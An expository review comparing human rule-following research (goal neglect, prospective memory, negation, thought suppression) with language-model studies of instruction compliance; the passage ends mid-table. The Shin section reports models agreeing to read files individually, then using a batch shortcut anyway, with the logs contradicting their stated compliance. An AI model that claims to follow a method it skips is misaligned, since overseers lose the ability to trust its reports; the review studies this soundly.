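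This resembles human neglect because a familiar response overrides a correctly stated rule. However, the prompt also told the model to maximise its total reward, and a button that has given high rewards may seem to serve that goal better than an unknown one. The model may have faced two conflicting instructions and resolved the conflict badly. People in the letter task have no such reason to ignore the plus.

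### Agreeing to a method and taking a shortcut

Some instructions specify how to do a task as well as what to produce. An auditor may want an assistant to open every file individually, for example, even if a faster method gives a similar report. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, tested whether models follow such instructions in 2,031 sessions, mostly with six models from 2024 and 2025. In the first experiment, the models had 50 files to check and could either read them one at a time or use a tool that processed them as a batch. A log recorded which tools they used. Shin defines the gap as

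compliance gap = share of sessions in which the model says it will comply − share in which the log shows that it did

With the plainest wording, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to read the files individually in ten sessions out of ten and used the batch tool in all ten, a gap of 100 percentage points. None of the other models read the files individually either. Other wordings changed this a great deal, as these average percentages of files read individually show:

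| Model | "check these files" | "do NOT batch read" | "as a senior auditor" | "deadline tomorrow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 100 | 31 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 93 | 60 | 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 62 | 48 |

The zeros in the first column, the study's main result, are difficult to interpret. Claude's replies suggest that the prompt asked for individual reading, but Shin summarises this condition only as "check these files". If the models were told nothing more about the method, they did not disobey by using the batch tool. When the prompt explicitly ruled out batch reading, four of the six models complied at least 90% of the time. GPT-4o never complied in that condition, which is better evidence of a gap between knowing an instruction and following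 it.

The table also shows no sign of the link with intelligence found in humans. GPT-4o-mini, the smaller and less capable of the two OpenAI models, always obeyed the explicit ban, while GPT-4o always broke it. However, two models are too few to establish a trend.

Shin then removed the batch tool for three models. Average compliance rose from 0% to 74.7%, with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini reaching 100% and Llama only 24%. The models could therefore do the task as instructed. But removing the tool made the shortcut impossible, so the result does not show that the instruction had more influence on them. Llama's result is odd because it left most of the reading undone even without the batch tool.

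Compliance also depended on the type of task. Models followed the procedure 97% of the time when they had to record a reason for each decision, but only 4% of the time when they had to find and mask personal data before analysing a document, even though the masking task offered no batch tool.

### Following a rule without being able to name it

A model can also follow a rule without knowing it. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. In one version, the model learned from recipes in which a program had replaced these ingredients. In another, it received a higher reward the more of the five it left out. Neither version mentioned a ban.

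The model avoided all five ingredients in 4% of its answers before training and about 90% afterwards. Agarwal then asked it to list ingredients that a traditional chef would use but it would avoid. The average number of the five banned ingredients it listed fell from 0.48 to 0.16 after training on examples and 0.07 after training with rewards. Adding 20 examples in which the model listed its banned ingredients did not help.

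The model had no ban to report before training, so its original 0.48 must have come from guesses or its own habits, and training did not simply remove an ability to name what it avoided. After training, it also mentioned the banned ingredients less often when describing what other people cook. Before training, 93% of its descriptions of a chef's ingredients included at least one of them, compared with 36% after training on examples and 14% after training with rewards. It seems to have learned to suppress certain words regardless of who was cooking.

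Agarwal points out that some information about the constraint remained available. When asked which ingredients it would use, the model was right 87.8% of the time about whether each banned ingredient would appear in its recipe. A guess based on how often it avoided each ingredient overall would have been right 77.4% of the time. But a list of ingredients is close to a recipe, so the model could answer both questions consistently without representing any rule.

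Schmied and colleagues' model stated a rule without following it, and Agarwal's did the reverse. Together, these results seem to suggest that the stated and executable forms of a rule are separate, but they come from different models and different rules. Agarwal's model also learned its rule from training, not from an instruction, so its closest human parallel is a habit that someone has picked up without noticing.

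### Neglect, rewards or effort?

When a model states an instruction and does not follow it, the instruction may have failed to gain control of its actions, as in human goal neglect. But Shin offers another explanation, which is that training rewarded what models wrote and not how they worked. Suppose that two sessions end with the same reply *y*, but in one the model read every file (behaviour *b*₁) and in the other it used the batch tool (*b*₂). If the reward *R* depends only on the reply, then

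R(y, b₁) = R(y, b₂)

and training gives the model no reason to prefer the instructed method. Shin presents a theorem that makes a compliance gap inevitable under such training. The equation alone does not imply that, because it gives the model no reason to prefer the shortcut either. To get from indifference to a gap, the proof assumes that models choose whichever behaviour takes less effort. So the explanation from rewards needs a third one, that a cheaper route was available. The theorem also does not cover models whose developers reward the actions themselves.

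Effort cannot explain why the model chose familiar buttons in the button game, because naming a new button takes no more work than naming a familiar one. In the smallest Gemma2 model, with 2 billion parameters, the preference came partly from repetition. When one button appeared very often in the record of earlier presses, this model chose it 96% of the time, even if its rewards were low. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time and instead favoured the familiar buttons with the highest rewards. These effects of context are the closest parallel to human neglect in the three studies.

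In Shin's experiments, effort and rewards are harder to separate as explanations. The failures in the masking task show that models can deviate from a procedure without a batch tool, but skipping a step also saves effort. The 97% compliance in the task with recorded reasons fits the reward explanation, since human raters can see the reasons and may prefer answers that include them. But an instruction to write a reason may also just be easier to follow.

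The effect of the deadline does not fit the effort explanation. People in a hurry would be more tempted by a shortcut, but the models read far more files individually when the prompt mentioned a deadline. On average, the deadline worked better than the explicit ban (75% compared with 66%). The deadline may have made the task seem more important, or the prompts may have differed in some other way. Shin also found that models used the batch tool just as much when it gave deceptive results, so they do not seem to have weighed its speed against its accuracy.

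Researchers could separate the explanations more clearly by adapting the 2008 experiment. Two groups of prompts would contain the same files, tools and instruction to read each file individually, but one group would also include rules for a type of file that, according to the prompt, will not appear. The extra rules would not change the effort involved or the rewards in past training, so only the neglect explanation predicts that they would reduce compliance. Researchers could also make the instructed method the quicker one. If models still failed to use it, saving effort could not be the reason. None of the three studies included either test.

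All three studies also used models that are well behind those of late 2026, and two have a single author. Shin ran only ten sessions per combination of model and wording in the main experiment, and Agarwal tested one model on one kind of task. The three studies show that some models can state a rule and still not follow it, but not how often this happens in current models.

### What helps people and models

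Correcting mistakes seems to help both people and models. Weak feedback about errors is one of the conditions that produce neglect in people. In Shin's experiments, a single correction during the session made the models follow the procedure in all 30 cases. Corrections may not work for the same reason in both, because a correction also tells a model more explicitly what the user wants.

Dividing a task into distinct parts may help too. Adults in Bhandari and Duncan's experiment were unaffected by extra rules that belonged to a different part, and young children do better at switching to a new sorting rule when the two features appear in separate places. In a partly similar version of Shin's file task, models had to report on each file before opening the next. Average compliance was 63%, compared with 0% when they only had to read the files. But the reports also made each step visible in the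 text, so the division into steps may not be what raised compliance.

Encouragement is less reliable. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most models did not fully use their abilities in tasks such as arranging blocks, and that prompts meant to motivate them made only a modest difference. Repeating an instruction may be more useful. In Shin's study, compliance was 65% when the instruction appeared in several places and 26% when it appeared only in a tool's description.

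Training has had mixed results. Schmied and colleagues rewarded the two smaller Gemma2 models for earning more in the button game. Both then chose better, and the smallest also explored more. An extra reward for trying new buttons raised the share of buttons the smallest model explored from 50% to 70%. In a small pilot by Shin, two open models learned from examples to choose the right tool more often, but they still never completed the whole procedure. Practice probably helps people too, since neglect mainly affects new tasks, but it can't help someone who has to get an instruction right the first time.

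Outside checks don't depend on what a person or model says. Shin gave nine people only the models' written output, and their majority verdict correctly identified none of 15 sessions in which the model had followed the procedure. The tool log makes this easy to check. Shin compares such logs with the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, which requires operating teams to confirm each safety step aloud. In a study of 7,688 patients at eight hospitals, complications fell from 11% to 7% after the hospitals introduced the checklist. However, surgeons already know these steps well, so the checklist helps with routines that people skip, which may be a different problem from a new rule that a person or model never starts to follow.

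## Keeping instructions active during other work

Some instructions can't be followed right away. Someone who agrees to email a colleague after lunch has to do other things first, then remember the email without being reminded. Psychologists use the term prospective memory for remembering to carry out an intention later. As in goal neglect, people who fail to act can often still state the instruction if asked.

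In the standard laboratory test, people do a demanding task (the ongoing task) and also have to respond in a special way when a certain event (the cue) occurs. *Is Prospective Memory Monitoring Governed by Dual Processes* traces this test to Einstein and McDaniel. For example, people might judge whether strings of letters are words, with an instruction to press a different key if they see "tiger". They have to notice the cue and also recall what to do. *Differential contributions of working memory and inhibitory control to prospective memory* treats these as separate demands that may rely on different abilities.

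### Watching for the cue

Psychologists disagree about how people notice the cue. According to one theory, PAM (preparatory attentional and memory processes), people always have to use some attention to watch for it. This should slow the ongoing task, and people who slow down more should catch more cues. *Loads and loads and loads* cites studies that found both patterns, but also others in which an added intention did not slow people at all.

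The rival multiprocess theory holds that a cue can also bring an intention to mind without monitoring, as when passing a grocery shop reminds someone to buy milk. According to *Improving children's ability to remember intentions*, this tends to happen when the cue is easy to notice or closely linked to the intended action. People need to monitor when the cue is hard to notice or when they have to act at a certain time.

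Reaction times can't fully settle the dispute, because slowing may be too small to detect and people may monitor even when they don't need to. In *Distinct monitoring strategies underlie costs and performance in prospective memory*, Koslov, Bulls and Lewis-Peacock (2022) treated slowing as only an indirect measure of monitoring and also tracked eye movements. Still, the experiments that found no slowing are easier to explain if there are two routes.

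The second route, in which the cue itself reminds people what to do, also takes some attention. *The effect of stress on prospective memory in robotic command and control* describes two experiments in which Harrison and colleagues encouraged people to rely on this route. A moderately demanding extra task did not interfere with it, but generating random numbers did.

People can strengthen the link between cue and action themselves. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed doing this with if-then plans, such as "if I finish breakfast, then I will take my tablet". Unlike a goal such as "I want to take my tablets regularly", the plan ties the action to a specific event that will happen anyway. Such a plan has the same form as an experimenter's stimulus-response rule, except that people give it to themselves.

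A 2006 meta-analysis of 94 tests by Gollwitzer and Sheeran found that having a plan gave an average benefit of *d* = 0.65, where *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan does better than about 74% of people without one. A 2024 meta-analysis of 642 tests by Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. At 0.27, that share falls to about 61%. Many of the tests concerned goals such as healthier eating, so these figures don't isolate the benefit for prospective memory.

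### Formatting rules and a second task

Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, tested whether extra work makes language models miss instructions too. The prompts were writing requests with a rule that a program can check, such as an article entirely in capital letters. Mittal then added a second task and measured the drop in compliance:

Δ = CR(*I* alone) − CR(*I* + *T*)

Here CR is the compliance rate, *I* is the instruction and *T* is the added task. The word "alone" is slightly misleading because the original prompt already includes a writing task.

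The study used over 8,000 prompts and three models from 2024 and 2025. These are their compliance rates in percent:

| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| Trivia question | 82.2 | 83.0 | 87.8 |
| Multiple-choice question | 82.0 | 77.4 | 86.2 |
| One maths problem | 83.6 | 78.5 | 81.9 |
| Three maths problems | 71.1 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
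| Five maths problems | 66.7 | 72.2 | 70.4 |
| Article to summarise | 77.5 | 78.9 | 86.8 |

Mittal reports drops of 2% to 21%, but the table shows drops of 1.1 to 19.5 percentage points. Every added task lowered compliance, but more work did not always lower it further. DeepSeek and Llama followed the rule more often with three maths problems than with one.

Compliance fell most for instructions about the end of the response. Adding one maths problem reduced DeepSeek's compliance with a required closing phrase by 50 percentage points, and the other two models' by 17. Compliance with rules against using certain words hardly fell. Mittal compares the closing phrase to a delayed intention, since the model has to produce a lot of other text before the phrase is due. But each type of instruction had only six prompts, repeated in three runs, so the figures for single types are rough.

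Some of the failures are also hard to call forgetting. In one prompt, o4-mini had to finish a rap song with "Peace!" and add no words after it, then summarize a news article. The model ended the song correctly but failed the check because it wrote the summary underneath. Many people would have done the same, because the rule seemed to be about the song. In another prompt, DeepSeek had to avoid commas in its response. It used none when rewriting a sentence but then used two in the arithmetic, which is a clearer lapse.

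### What the reminder changed

Mittal also tried to raise compliance with prompts that stated the rule under a heading marking it as important and ended with a reminder to follow all the formatting instructions. Compliance rose to between 90% and 100%, often higher than without any added task.

This changed both the heading and the reminder, and Mittal did not test them separately. The new prompts also dropped the original writing request. That left only one task, so it was clear which part of the response the rule covered. This clarity may have contributed as much to the improvement as the reminder did.

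A further experiment by Mittal better isolates the reminder's effect. Prompts contained one to five rules and up to three maths problems, with or without a closing reminder. On average, the reminder raised the share of responses that followed every rule by 5.8 percentage points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. With only ten prompts per combination, the results varied widely, and in one case compliance was 30 points lower with the reminder.

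Repeating the rules may work better than a general reminder that they exist. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an earlier test in which users added formatting requirements over a conversation of up to 20 turns. Three models satisfied 81% of the requirements at the first turn and 64% at the twentieth. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 points on average. But the models then no longer had to find requirements scattered through the conversation, so the gain doesn't show that they had the same problem as a person who forgets to act.

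### Acting without a question

Tasks in which an earlier detail becomes relevant several turns later are closer to everyday prospective memory. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,265 such tasks. In a typical one, the user mentions putting a cello in the boot of a taxi, talks about other things and then writes "I've arrived". The model should bring up the cello without being asked.

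The researchers also asked about the fact directly in the same conversations, to check whether models could still retrieve it. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered at least 98% of these questions correctly, even after 100,000 tokens. But at that length it gave the reminder unprompted in under 40% of cases, down from over 90% when the conversation contained little else. The rate of unprompted reminders for Qwen3-235B, a reasoning model, fell from 96% to 44%.

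Counting only missed reminders would overrate models that give too many. In some tasks, no reminder was due because the danger had already passed, for example because the user had restored a security setting. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort gave 98% of the reminders due in short conversations, but responded correctly in only 44% of the cases where none was due. GPT-4o gave only 63% of the due reminders, but responded correctly in 83% of the cases where none was due.

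Most of these tasks don't test instruction following, because the user never asks for a reminder. When Zhang and colleagues added such a request, GPT-4.1 did much better. On tasks about changes in a situation, such as where an object is, its accuracy rose from 57% to 100% in short conversations and from 32% to 81% at 40,000 tokens. But when the user made another request in the same message as the cue, the model gave only 60% of reminders, even in short conversations where the user had explicitly asked for them.

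Accuracy also depended on the kind of cue. In tasks about rules the user had set, the later message usually repeated words from the rule, and accuracy stayed at about 90% even at 100,000 tokens. People also do better when the cue is closely linked to the intention. The cause could be simpler in the model, however, because shared words make earlier text easier to find for almost any system that searches text.

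*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested models on delayed tasks in a simulated week while they kept up an ongoing activity. The best set-up used GPT-5.4 and scored 65.1% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed actions and false alarms. None of the strategies for improving performance worked best for every model.

People often rely on calendars and alarms for such tasks, and software can provide similar support. *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (2026) describes a system that stores each intention as a record outside the model and tracks it with ordinary code. The model handles only narrower questions of interpretation. With this help, small models beat the published large-model set-up on PM-Bench.

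### When instructions make a task harder

If monitoring for a cue slows people down, instructions might also make a model worse at its main task. Mittal's most dramatic figure is a fall in o4-mini's maths accuracy from 93% to 27%, but this compares one problem without a formatting rule to three problems with the rule. With a single problem, adding the rule lowered o4-mini's accuracy from 93% to 86%, DeepSeek's by about 3 points and Llama's by 11. With five problems and the rule, o4-mini was right 54% of the time, twice as often as with three. A simple account based on load would predict lower accuracy with five.

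Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, designed a measure called SustainScore to test for such a cost. They first collected problems that a model had solved. They then added five instructions that described the correct answer it had given, such as its length, its method or a word it contained. The measure is

SustainScore = share of these problems that the model still solves with the added instructions

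In principle, every model could score 100% by repeating its first answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of 21 models, scored 91.4%, and many models with 32 to 72 billion parameters scored between 65% and 82%. One of them, GLM-Z1-32B, solved only 38% of the programming problems it had solved before.

Part of this loss would occur without the instructions. When Qi and colleagues reworded maths problems to make them as long as the versions with instructions, six models kept between 92.6% and 97.9% of their successes, compared with 86.5% to 91.3% when the instructions were added. Qwen2.5-14B lost 6.8 points from rewording alone and 9.7 from the added instructions. The design makes some loss likely because it includes only problems that a model has already solved. Any change to the prompt can make the model fail a problem it had narrowly solved, and the test includes no earlier failures that could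 become successes and offset this.

Some of the remaining failures were also correct solutions in the wrong format for the automatic checker. So the instructions do seem to interfere with problem solving, but less than the scores suggest, at least in maths.

The researchers also found that models attended more to the instructions during failed answers than successful ones, especially towards the end. This fits poorly with Mittal's suggestion that a demanding task crowds out the instruction, although the two studies measured different failures. Difficulty could also cause the heavy attention, if models attend more to a rule when they have trouble satisfying it.

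### How many instructions at once?

Even small failure rates add up. Suppose that a model follows each of ten instructions 95% of the time, and that failing one makes it no more or less likely to fail another. The probability that it follows all ten is

P(all) = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A model that follows each of ten instructions 95% of the time follows 9.5 on average, but four in ten of its responses break at least one. To get all ten right in 95% of responses, it would have to follow each one about 99.5% of the time. With 80 instructions at 95% each, fewer than 2% of responses would be flawless. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports that almost no responses were flawless at 80 instructions for any of the five models. We would expect this result even from models that follow each instruction quite reliably.

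*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) found that failures on different rules are roughly independent, as assumed. The study gave 15 models between one and 12 rules at a time, leaving out combinations that were impossible to satisfy. Failures were only weakly correlated, and the correlation arose mostly because some rules depend on the same feature. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that depends on the sentence count.

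Independent errors are not the whole explanation, because the models also followed each single rule less often when there were more of them. Across models, the average compliance rate with *k* rules was close to

72% × 0.922^(*k* − 1)

which gives 72% for one rule and 41% for eight. The share of responses that satisfied every rule first dropped below half at seven rules for GPT-5.5, at six for Claude 4.7 Opus and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models. Asking the models to plan first made no consistent difference. Letting them correct their answers or try five times usually gained them one or two rules.

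In *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026), models followed about 96% of instructions when given only one. When given 20, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. Some of the instructions contradicted each other, such as limits of at most 50 and at least 150 words. With 20 instructions drawn from a pool of 22, any two appear together more than 80% of the time, so even a perfect model would have failed some. Anand and Chattaraj also found interference in about 12% of the pairs that could be satisfied together, although this figure falls outside the interval they give for it, 4.6% to 11.6%.

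How many instructions a model can follow depends heavily on the kind of instruction. Kutomanov had GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, replace certain words with others in a meaningless text. It could handle about 37 such rules while making the right replacement 95% of the time. In 2025, *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* tested 20 models on writing a business report that had to include up to 500 given words, and the best model included 68% of them. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports that result from a 2026 rerun of this test with newer models. Vasileva's lower limits come from more varied rules, and compliance with structural rules, such as the number of paragraphs, fell about twice as fast as compliance with rules about words.

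Measured compliance also depends on how researchers check it. Kutomanov notes that in *When Instructions Multiply*, by Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, another model judged that 66% of responses satisfied ten instructions, while a program found that only 21% did.

People's short-term memory is usually estimated to hold three to five units, a figure Kutomanov takes from Cowan. *Chunking of Control* (Farooqui, Gezici and Manly, 2023) describes a study by Logan that found a similar limit for task rules. People memorised a sequence of judgements about numbers, such as high or low, then odd or even. They responded slowly at the first, fourth and seventh steps, which suggests that they prepared about three rules at a time. Farooqui and colleagues found that people also divide up long tasks with nothing to memorise, so memory may not be the only reason people split tasks into parts.

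Vasileva points out that a ceiling of five or six rules is close to human limits, but does not claim a shared mechanism. The resemblance is probably a coincidence, because most of the models fell below the 50% threshold well before five rules, that threshold is arbitrary, and a weaker model can handle 37 word replacements.

### Is there a shared limit?

Unlike a person, a language model keeps the instruction in its context, where attention can reach it at every step. But people who miss a cue often still remember the instruction, so this difference matters less than it might seem. Similarly, GPT-4o in TriggerBench could supply the relevant fact when asked but often failed to act on it. In both cases, we need to explain why available information has no effect at the right moment.

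In people, part of the answer is that monitoring competes with the ongoing task for attention. A model has no equivalent of a tired or distracted watcher, but its attention has a limit of its own. In each attention head, the weights on all tokens add up to one. Suppose a token in the instruction has a relevance score of 5, and *n* other tokens each have a score of 0. The instruction's share is then

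e⁵ / (e⁵ + *n*)

or about 13% with 1,000 other tokens and 0.15% with 100,000. A direct question about the fact can raise the score enough to make up for this, while "I've arrived" may not. This would explain the gap in TriggerBench, but it is only a sketch, since real models have many heads that can learn to pick out a single token. It also doesn't explain why Qi and colleagues found more attention to instructions in failed answers.

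Zhang and colleagues argue that language models have something closer to humans' limited capacity. They had Qwen3-235B solve hard maths problems between the fact and the cue, and it gave fewer reminders as its reasoning grew longer. When its reasoning ran to between 30,000 and 50,000 tokens, the model gave the reminder 47% of the time after solving the problem and 38% of the time after failing it. They take this as a sign that failed attempts leave less spare capacity. But that range is wide enough that the failed attempts may have been longer on average, and their text may itself be more distracting.

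Some of the limits in Vasileva's study depended on the test settings. Fewer than half of DeepSeek V4 Pro's responses satisfied every rule once there were three rules, but when the model had more room to write, this didn't happen until there were five. For two of the GPT models, about half of the failures on possible tasks were refusals. Neither result is strong evidence of how many instructions a model can keep active.

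Interference between similar items is a more promising candidate for a cause shared by people and models. Kutomanov describes a test by Wang and Sun in which models read a stream of changing values and had to report the latest value for each name. With text length held constant, Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two names but less than 5% of the time with 46. In people, too, earlier information interferes with memory for later information. But Wang and Sun's test measures recall, and Vasileva found little sign that one instruction interferes with another. So far, the evidence suggests that people and models are affected in the same direction and, for the link between cue and instruction, under the same conditions, but it doesn't establish that they share a limit.

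## Instructions that say what not to do

When Mittal gave language models extra work, the models followed rules against using certain words almost as well as before. This is a little surprising because prohibitions are often said to backfire, as when people who try not to think of a white bear supposedly keep thinking of one.

"Don't" can introduce at least three kinds of request. A no-go instruction rules out any response, as in "if you see an E, do not press". A negative instruction rules out one response and requires another, as when a driving instructor says "don't turn left here" and expects the learner to go somewhere else. A suppression instruction forbids a thought or a topic, as in "do not mention sheep". Evidence about one kind may not apply to the others, and the white bear experiment concerns only suppression.

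### Rules for not responding

People can learn through practice to hold back a response. *Automatic effects of No-Go Instructions*, by Liefooghe, Degryse and Theeuwes, describes an experiment in which people practised responding to, say, non-living objects but not to living ones. When the rule later changed, they were slower to respond to the living things they had practised ignoring than to new ones.

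Liefooghe and colleagues used the inducer-diagnostic task to test whether just reading a no-go rule has a similar effect. In the first of two experiments, 31 students read rules such as "if Q, press left; if E, do not press". Before using these rules, they judged whether Qs and Es were upright or italic by pressing a left or right key. They were slower to judge the E, although they had never had to hold back a response to it. This effect tended to be larger after only reading the rules than after 40 practice trials with them.

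In a comparison condition, the waiting rule was "if E, press the space bar", and this slowed people about as much as "do not press" did. The slowing therefore does not show that the E put a brake on movement. On average across the conditions, people took 632 milliseconds to judge a letter with a no-go or space-bar rule, compared with 572 to 582 for a letter with a left or right rule. The judgement task used neither the space bar nor doing nothing as a response, so a waiting rule may interfere because it calls for something the current task does not use. People may store "do not press" as one more thing to do when an E appears.

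### Avoiding one response and choosing another

Negative instructions take more effort to follow than positive ones, because people have to work out what to do instead. Baumann and Ruge (2025), in *Implementation and recognition of novel negatively instructed stimulus-response rules*, studied how people do this with rules they have just read. In each of 36 rounds, participants saw six German nouns, one at a time. Each noun appeared on the left, in the middle or on the right, and each position stood for a finger. A green noun on the right meant "press with the right finger", and a red noun in the middle meant "press with any finger except the middle one".

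Four of the nouns then appeared four more times each, in the same colours but without the bars. Participants got no feedback until the end of the round, so they could not learn by trial and error. Finally, in a memory test, they saw nouns between the bars again and had to say whether each was in its original position. For a red noun, this tested whether they still remembered the forbidden finger.

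The 30 participants in the first experiment's final sample were slower on red nouns than on green ones from the first response. The difference was very large (Cohen's *f* = 1.42, where 0.4 counts as large). People got faster on both colours over the four repetitions, but the gap stayed the same. Baumann and Ruge had expected it to shrink, as it does when the difficulty comes from having more ordinary rules to learn. Accuracy is less informative, because a random key press is right two times out of three for a red noun but only one time in three for a green one.

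At first, people often switched between the two permitted fingers when the same red noun came back, but they did this less and less. This suggests that they were forming a positive rule of their own, such as "castle means left". They still remembered the original rule, since they recognised the forbidden positions at well above chance, although less accurately than the positions of green nouns.

A larger experiment with 50 people in a brain scanner confirmed this pattern. It used different colours, and their meaning varied between participants, so the delay was not a reaction to the colour red.

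Another experiment, also with 30 participants, tested whether people prepare negative rules in advance. The nouns were white when people learned them and turned red or green only when it was time to respond. The gap between negative and positive rules was larger than in the first experiment, mainly because people were slower on the negative ones. So it helps to know beforehand that a response is forbidden. People in the first experiment may have started working out an alternative while they were still reading. Or people in the second may have automatically prepared the finger they were shown, and then had to hold it back when the noun turned red. This second explanation is plausible too, given the evidence that instructed rules can affect people's responses even when they don't want them to.

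### Why the delay persists

The delay has three likely sources. Applying the word "not" and choosing between two permitted fingers both take time, and the forbidden finger may compete with the chosen one. The decline in switching suggests the choice got easier, which should have reduced the delay. Baumann and Ruge propose that competition from the forbidden finger increased at the same time. This is possible, but the two changes would have had to cancel out almost exactly.

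Some of their other results do suggest that the forbidden rule stays active. In the first experiment and the larger one, people who better remembered the positions of red nouns they had not used also responded more slowly to the red nouns they did use (*r* = 0.32 to 0.51). But these correlations were exploratory, and the design gave people a reason to remember the forbidden rule. In the first experiment, for example, the memory test could double or halve the points they had earned in a round. The delay might fade faster if people had no reason to remember the rule.

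Negative rules may also help researchers distinguish the stated form of a rule from the form that drives action. With an ordinary rule, both forms specify the same response, so it is hard to tell which one a person is using. With "castle: not the middle finger", the stated rule mentions the middle finger, but the person presses with another. Baumann and Ruge suggest that the forbidden pairing remains mostly declarative while the chosen one becomes procedural. If so, people keep both forms at once, as brain imaging of ordinary rules also suggested.

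### Does the forbidden action come first?

Dudschig and Kaup (2020), in *Can We Prepare to Negate?*, removed the need to choose between permitted responses. Twenty people saw the German word for "not" or "now", followed by "left" or "right". With only two keys, "not left" means "right". People still took 645 milliseconds to respond to phrases with "not" and 525 to phrases with "now", and made about twice as many errors (6.2% compared with 3.2%). Having to choose therefore can't be the only reason people are slower and make more errors with negation. But these were familiar words rather than newly learned rules, so the result doesn't tell us how much of the delay in Baumann and Ruge's experiments came from choosing.

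The pause before "left" or "right" varied from 0.1 to 1.5 seconds. People responded faster after longer pauses, but the gap between "not" and "now" did not reliably shrink. Knowing that a reversal is coming is apparently not enough; people may also need to know what they have to reverse. That would also explain why advance notice helped Baumann and Ruge's participants, who had seen the whole negative rule.

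Recordings from an earlier experiment by Dudschig and Kaup suggest why. After "not left", activity over the motor cortex shifted first towards a left response and only then towards the right, so the forbidden response was partly activated before the correct one. *How Not to Fall for the White Bear* reports that people's movements similarly curved towards the forbidden side, and that this pull weakened when the previous trial had contained a negation, especially when negations were common. But responses to negated instructions never became faster than responses to affirmative ones, even when most instructions were negated.

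Other research points the opposite way. *Inhibitory Mechanisms in the Processing of Negations*, a review, concludes that sentences about actions usually engage the motor system more than other sentences do, and that negation reduces this difference. In *Comprehension of action negation involves inhibitory simulation*, Foroni and Semin (2013) found that activity in a muscle used for smiling increased when people read "I am smiling" and decreased when they read "I am not smiling".

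These findings may be compatible if activation comes first and inhibition follows. The tasks also differ, because someone reading "I am not smiling" has no alternative action to work out. In the two-key experiment, "left" meant "press left" on about half of the trials, so the word itself may have activated the left hand even after "not". The early activation therefore doesn't show that every prohibition makes people start doing the forbidden thing.

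### How well the white bear has replicated

In the original white bear experiment by Daniel Wegner and colleagues, people had to ring a bell whenever they said or thought of "white bear". *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (Niczyporuk, 2025) describes the standard design. One group first tries not to think of the bear, while a control group doesn't try to suppress the thought. Afterwards, both groups may think about anything. If the first group then thinks of the bear more than the control group, psychologists call this ironic rebound.

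Wegner explained the return of suppressed thoughts with two mental processes. One takes effort and looks for something else to think about. The other takes little effort and checks whether the unwanted thought has appeared, which requires keeping that thought accessible. The theory therefore predicts that the thought will rebound when people stop suppressing it, and that it will also appear more often during suppression if other demanding work leaves them too busy to keep finding distractions.

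The rebound has not replicated well. Three meta-analyses found a small to medium effect on average, but Niczyporuk points out that the effect went in the opposite direction in 18% of the cases in one and 46% in another. The average effect in the second of these was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. While people are suppressing a thought, they usually have it less often than people who are not trying to suppress it. The thought seems to become more frequent during suppression mainly when people are also doing other demanding work.

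The rebound has other possible explanations. People might resent the ban, or infer from their failures that they want to think about the bear. They may also connect the bear with whatever they used as a distraction, so the distraction later reminds them of the bear. The instruction is also vague. *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing* notes that people could follow "try not to think" by blocking all thoughts, picturing something else, or letting their minds wander.

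Think/no-think experiments, a rival method, suggest that suppression can last. People learn pairs of words, then see one word from a pair while trying to keep the other out of mind. Later, they remember the suppressed words less well than words from pairs that were left out of this step. In *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, people practised suppressing their fears. Three months later, the extra forgetting had worn off, but the fears had not rebounded.

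These experiments are about what people think, whereas most instructions to language models are about what the models write. A person who avoids saying "white bear" for five minutes has followed an instruction not to mention it, even if they thought about white bears the whole time.

### Two studies of forbidden words

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, looked for ironic rebound in models. They built 5,000 prompts that name a topic, forbid a word and then continue with distracting text. One asks the model to write about farm animals without mentioning sheep, and then continues with a sentence about cows and pigs. The researchers did not let the models write an answer. They measured how probable the forbidden word was as the next word, and defined rebound as

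rebound = log₂ *p*(forbidden word | text so far) − baseline

The baseline is the average of the same logarithm when the distracting text is longest. If the probability of "sheep" is 0.008 soon after the ban and 0.001 at baseline, the rebound is 3 bits, because the word is eight times as likely.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, measured something else. Their prompts asked, for example, for a description of an arctic environment. Some added "Do not mention white bear", others told the model to include one, and others said nothing about bears. For each of 17 concepts, the researchers trained a simple classifier to detect it in the model's internal activity:

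score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the model's activity at one layer, *w* and *b* are values the classifier has learned, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. A higher score means the concept is easier to recover.

| | Mann and colleagues | Ramnauth and Scassellati |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B |
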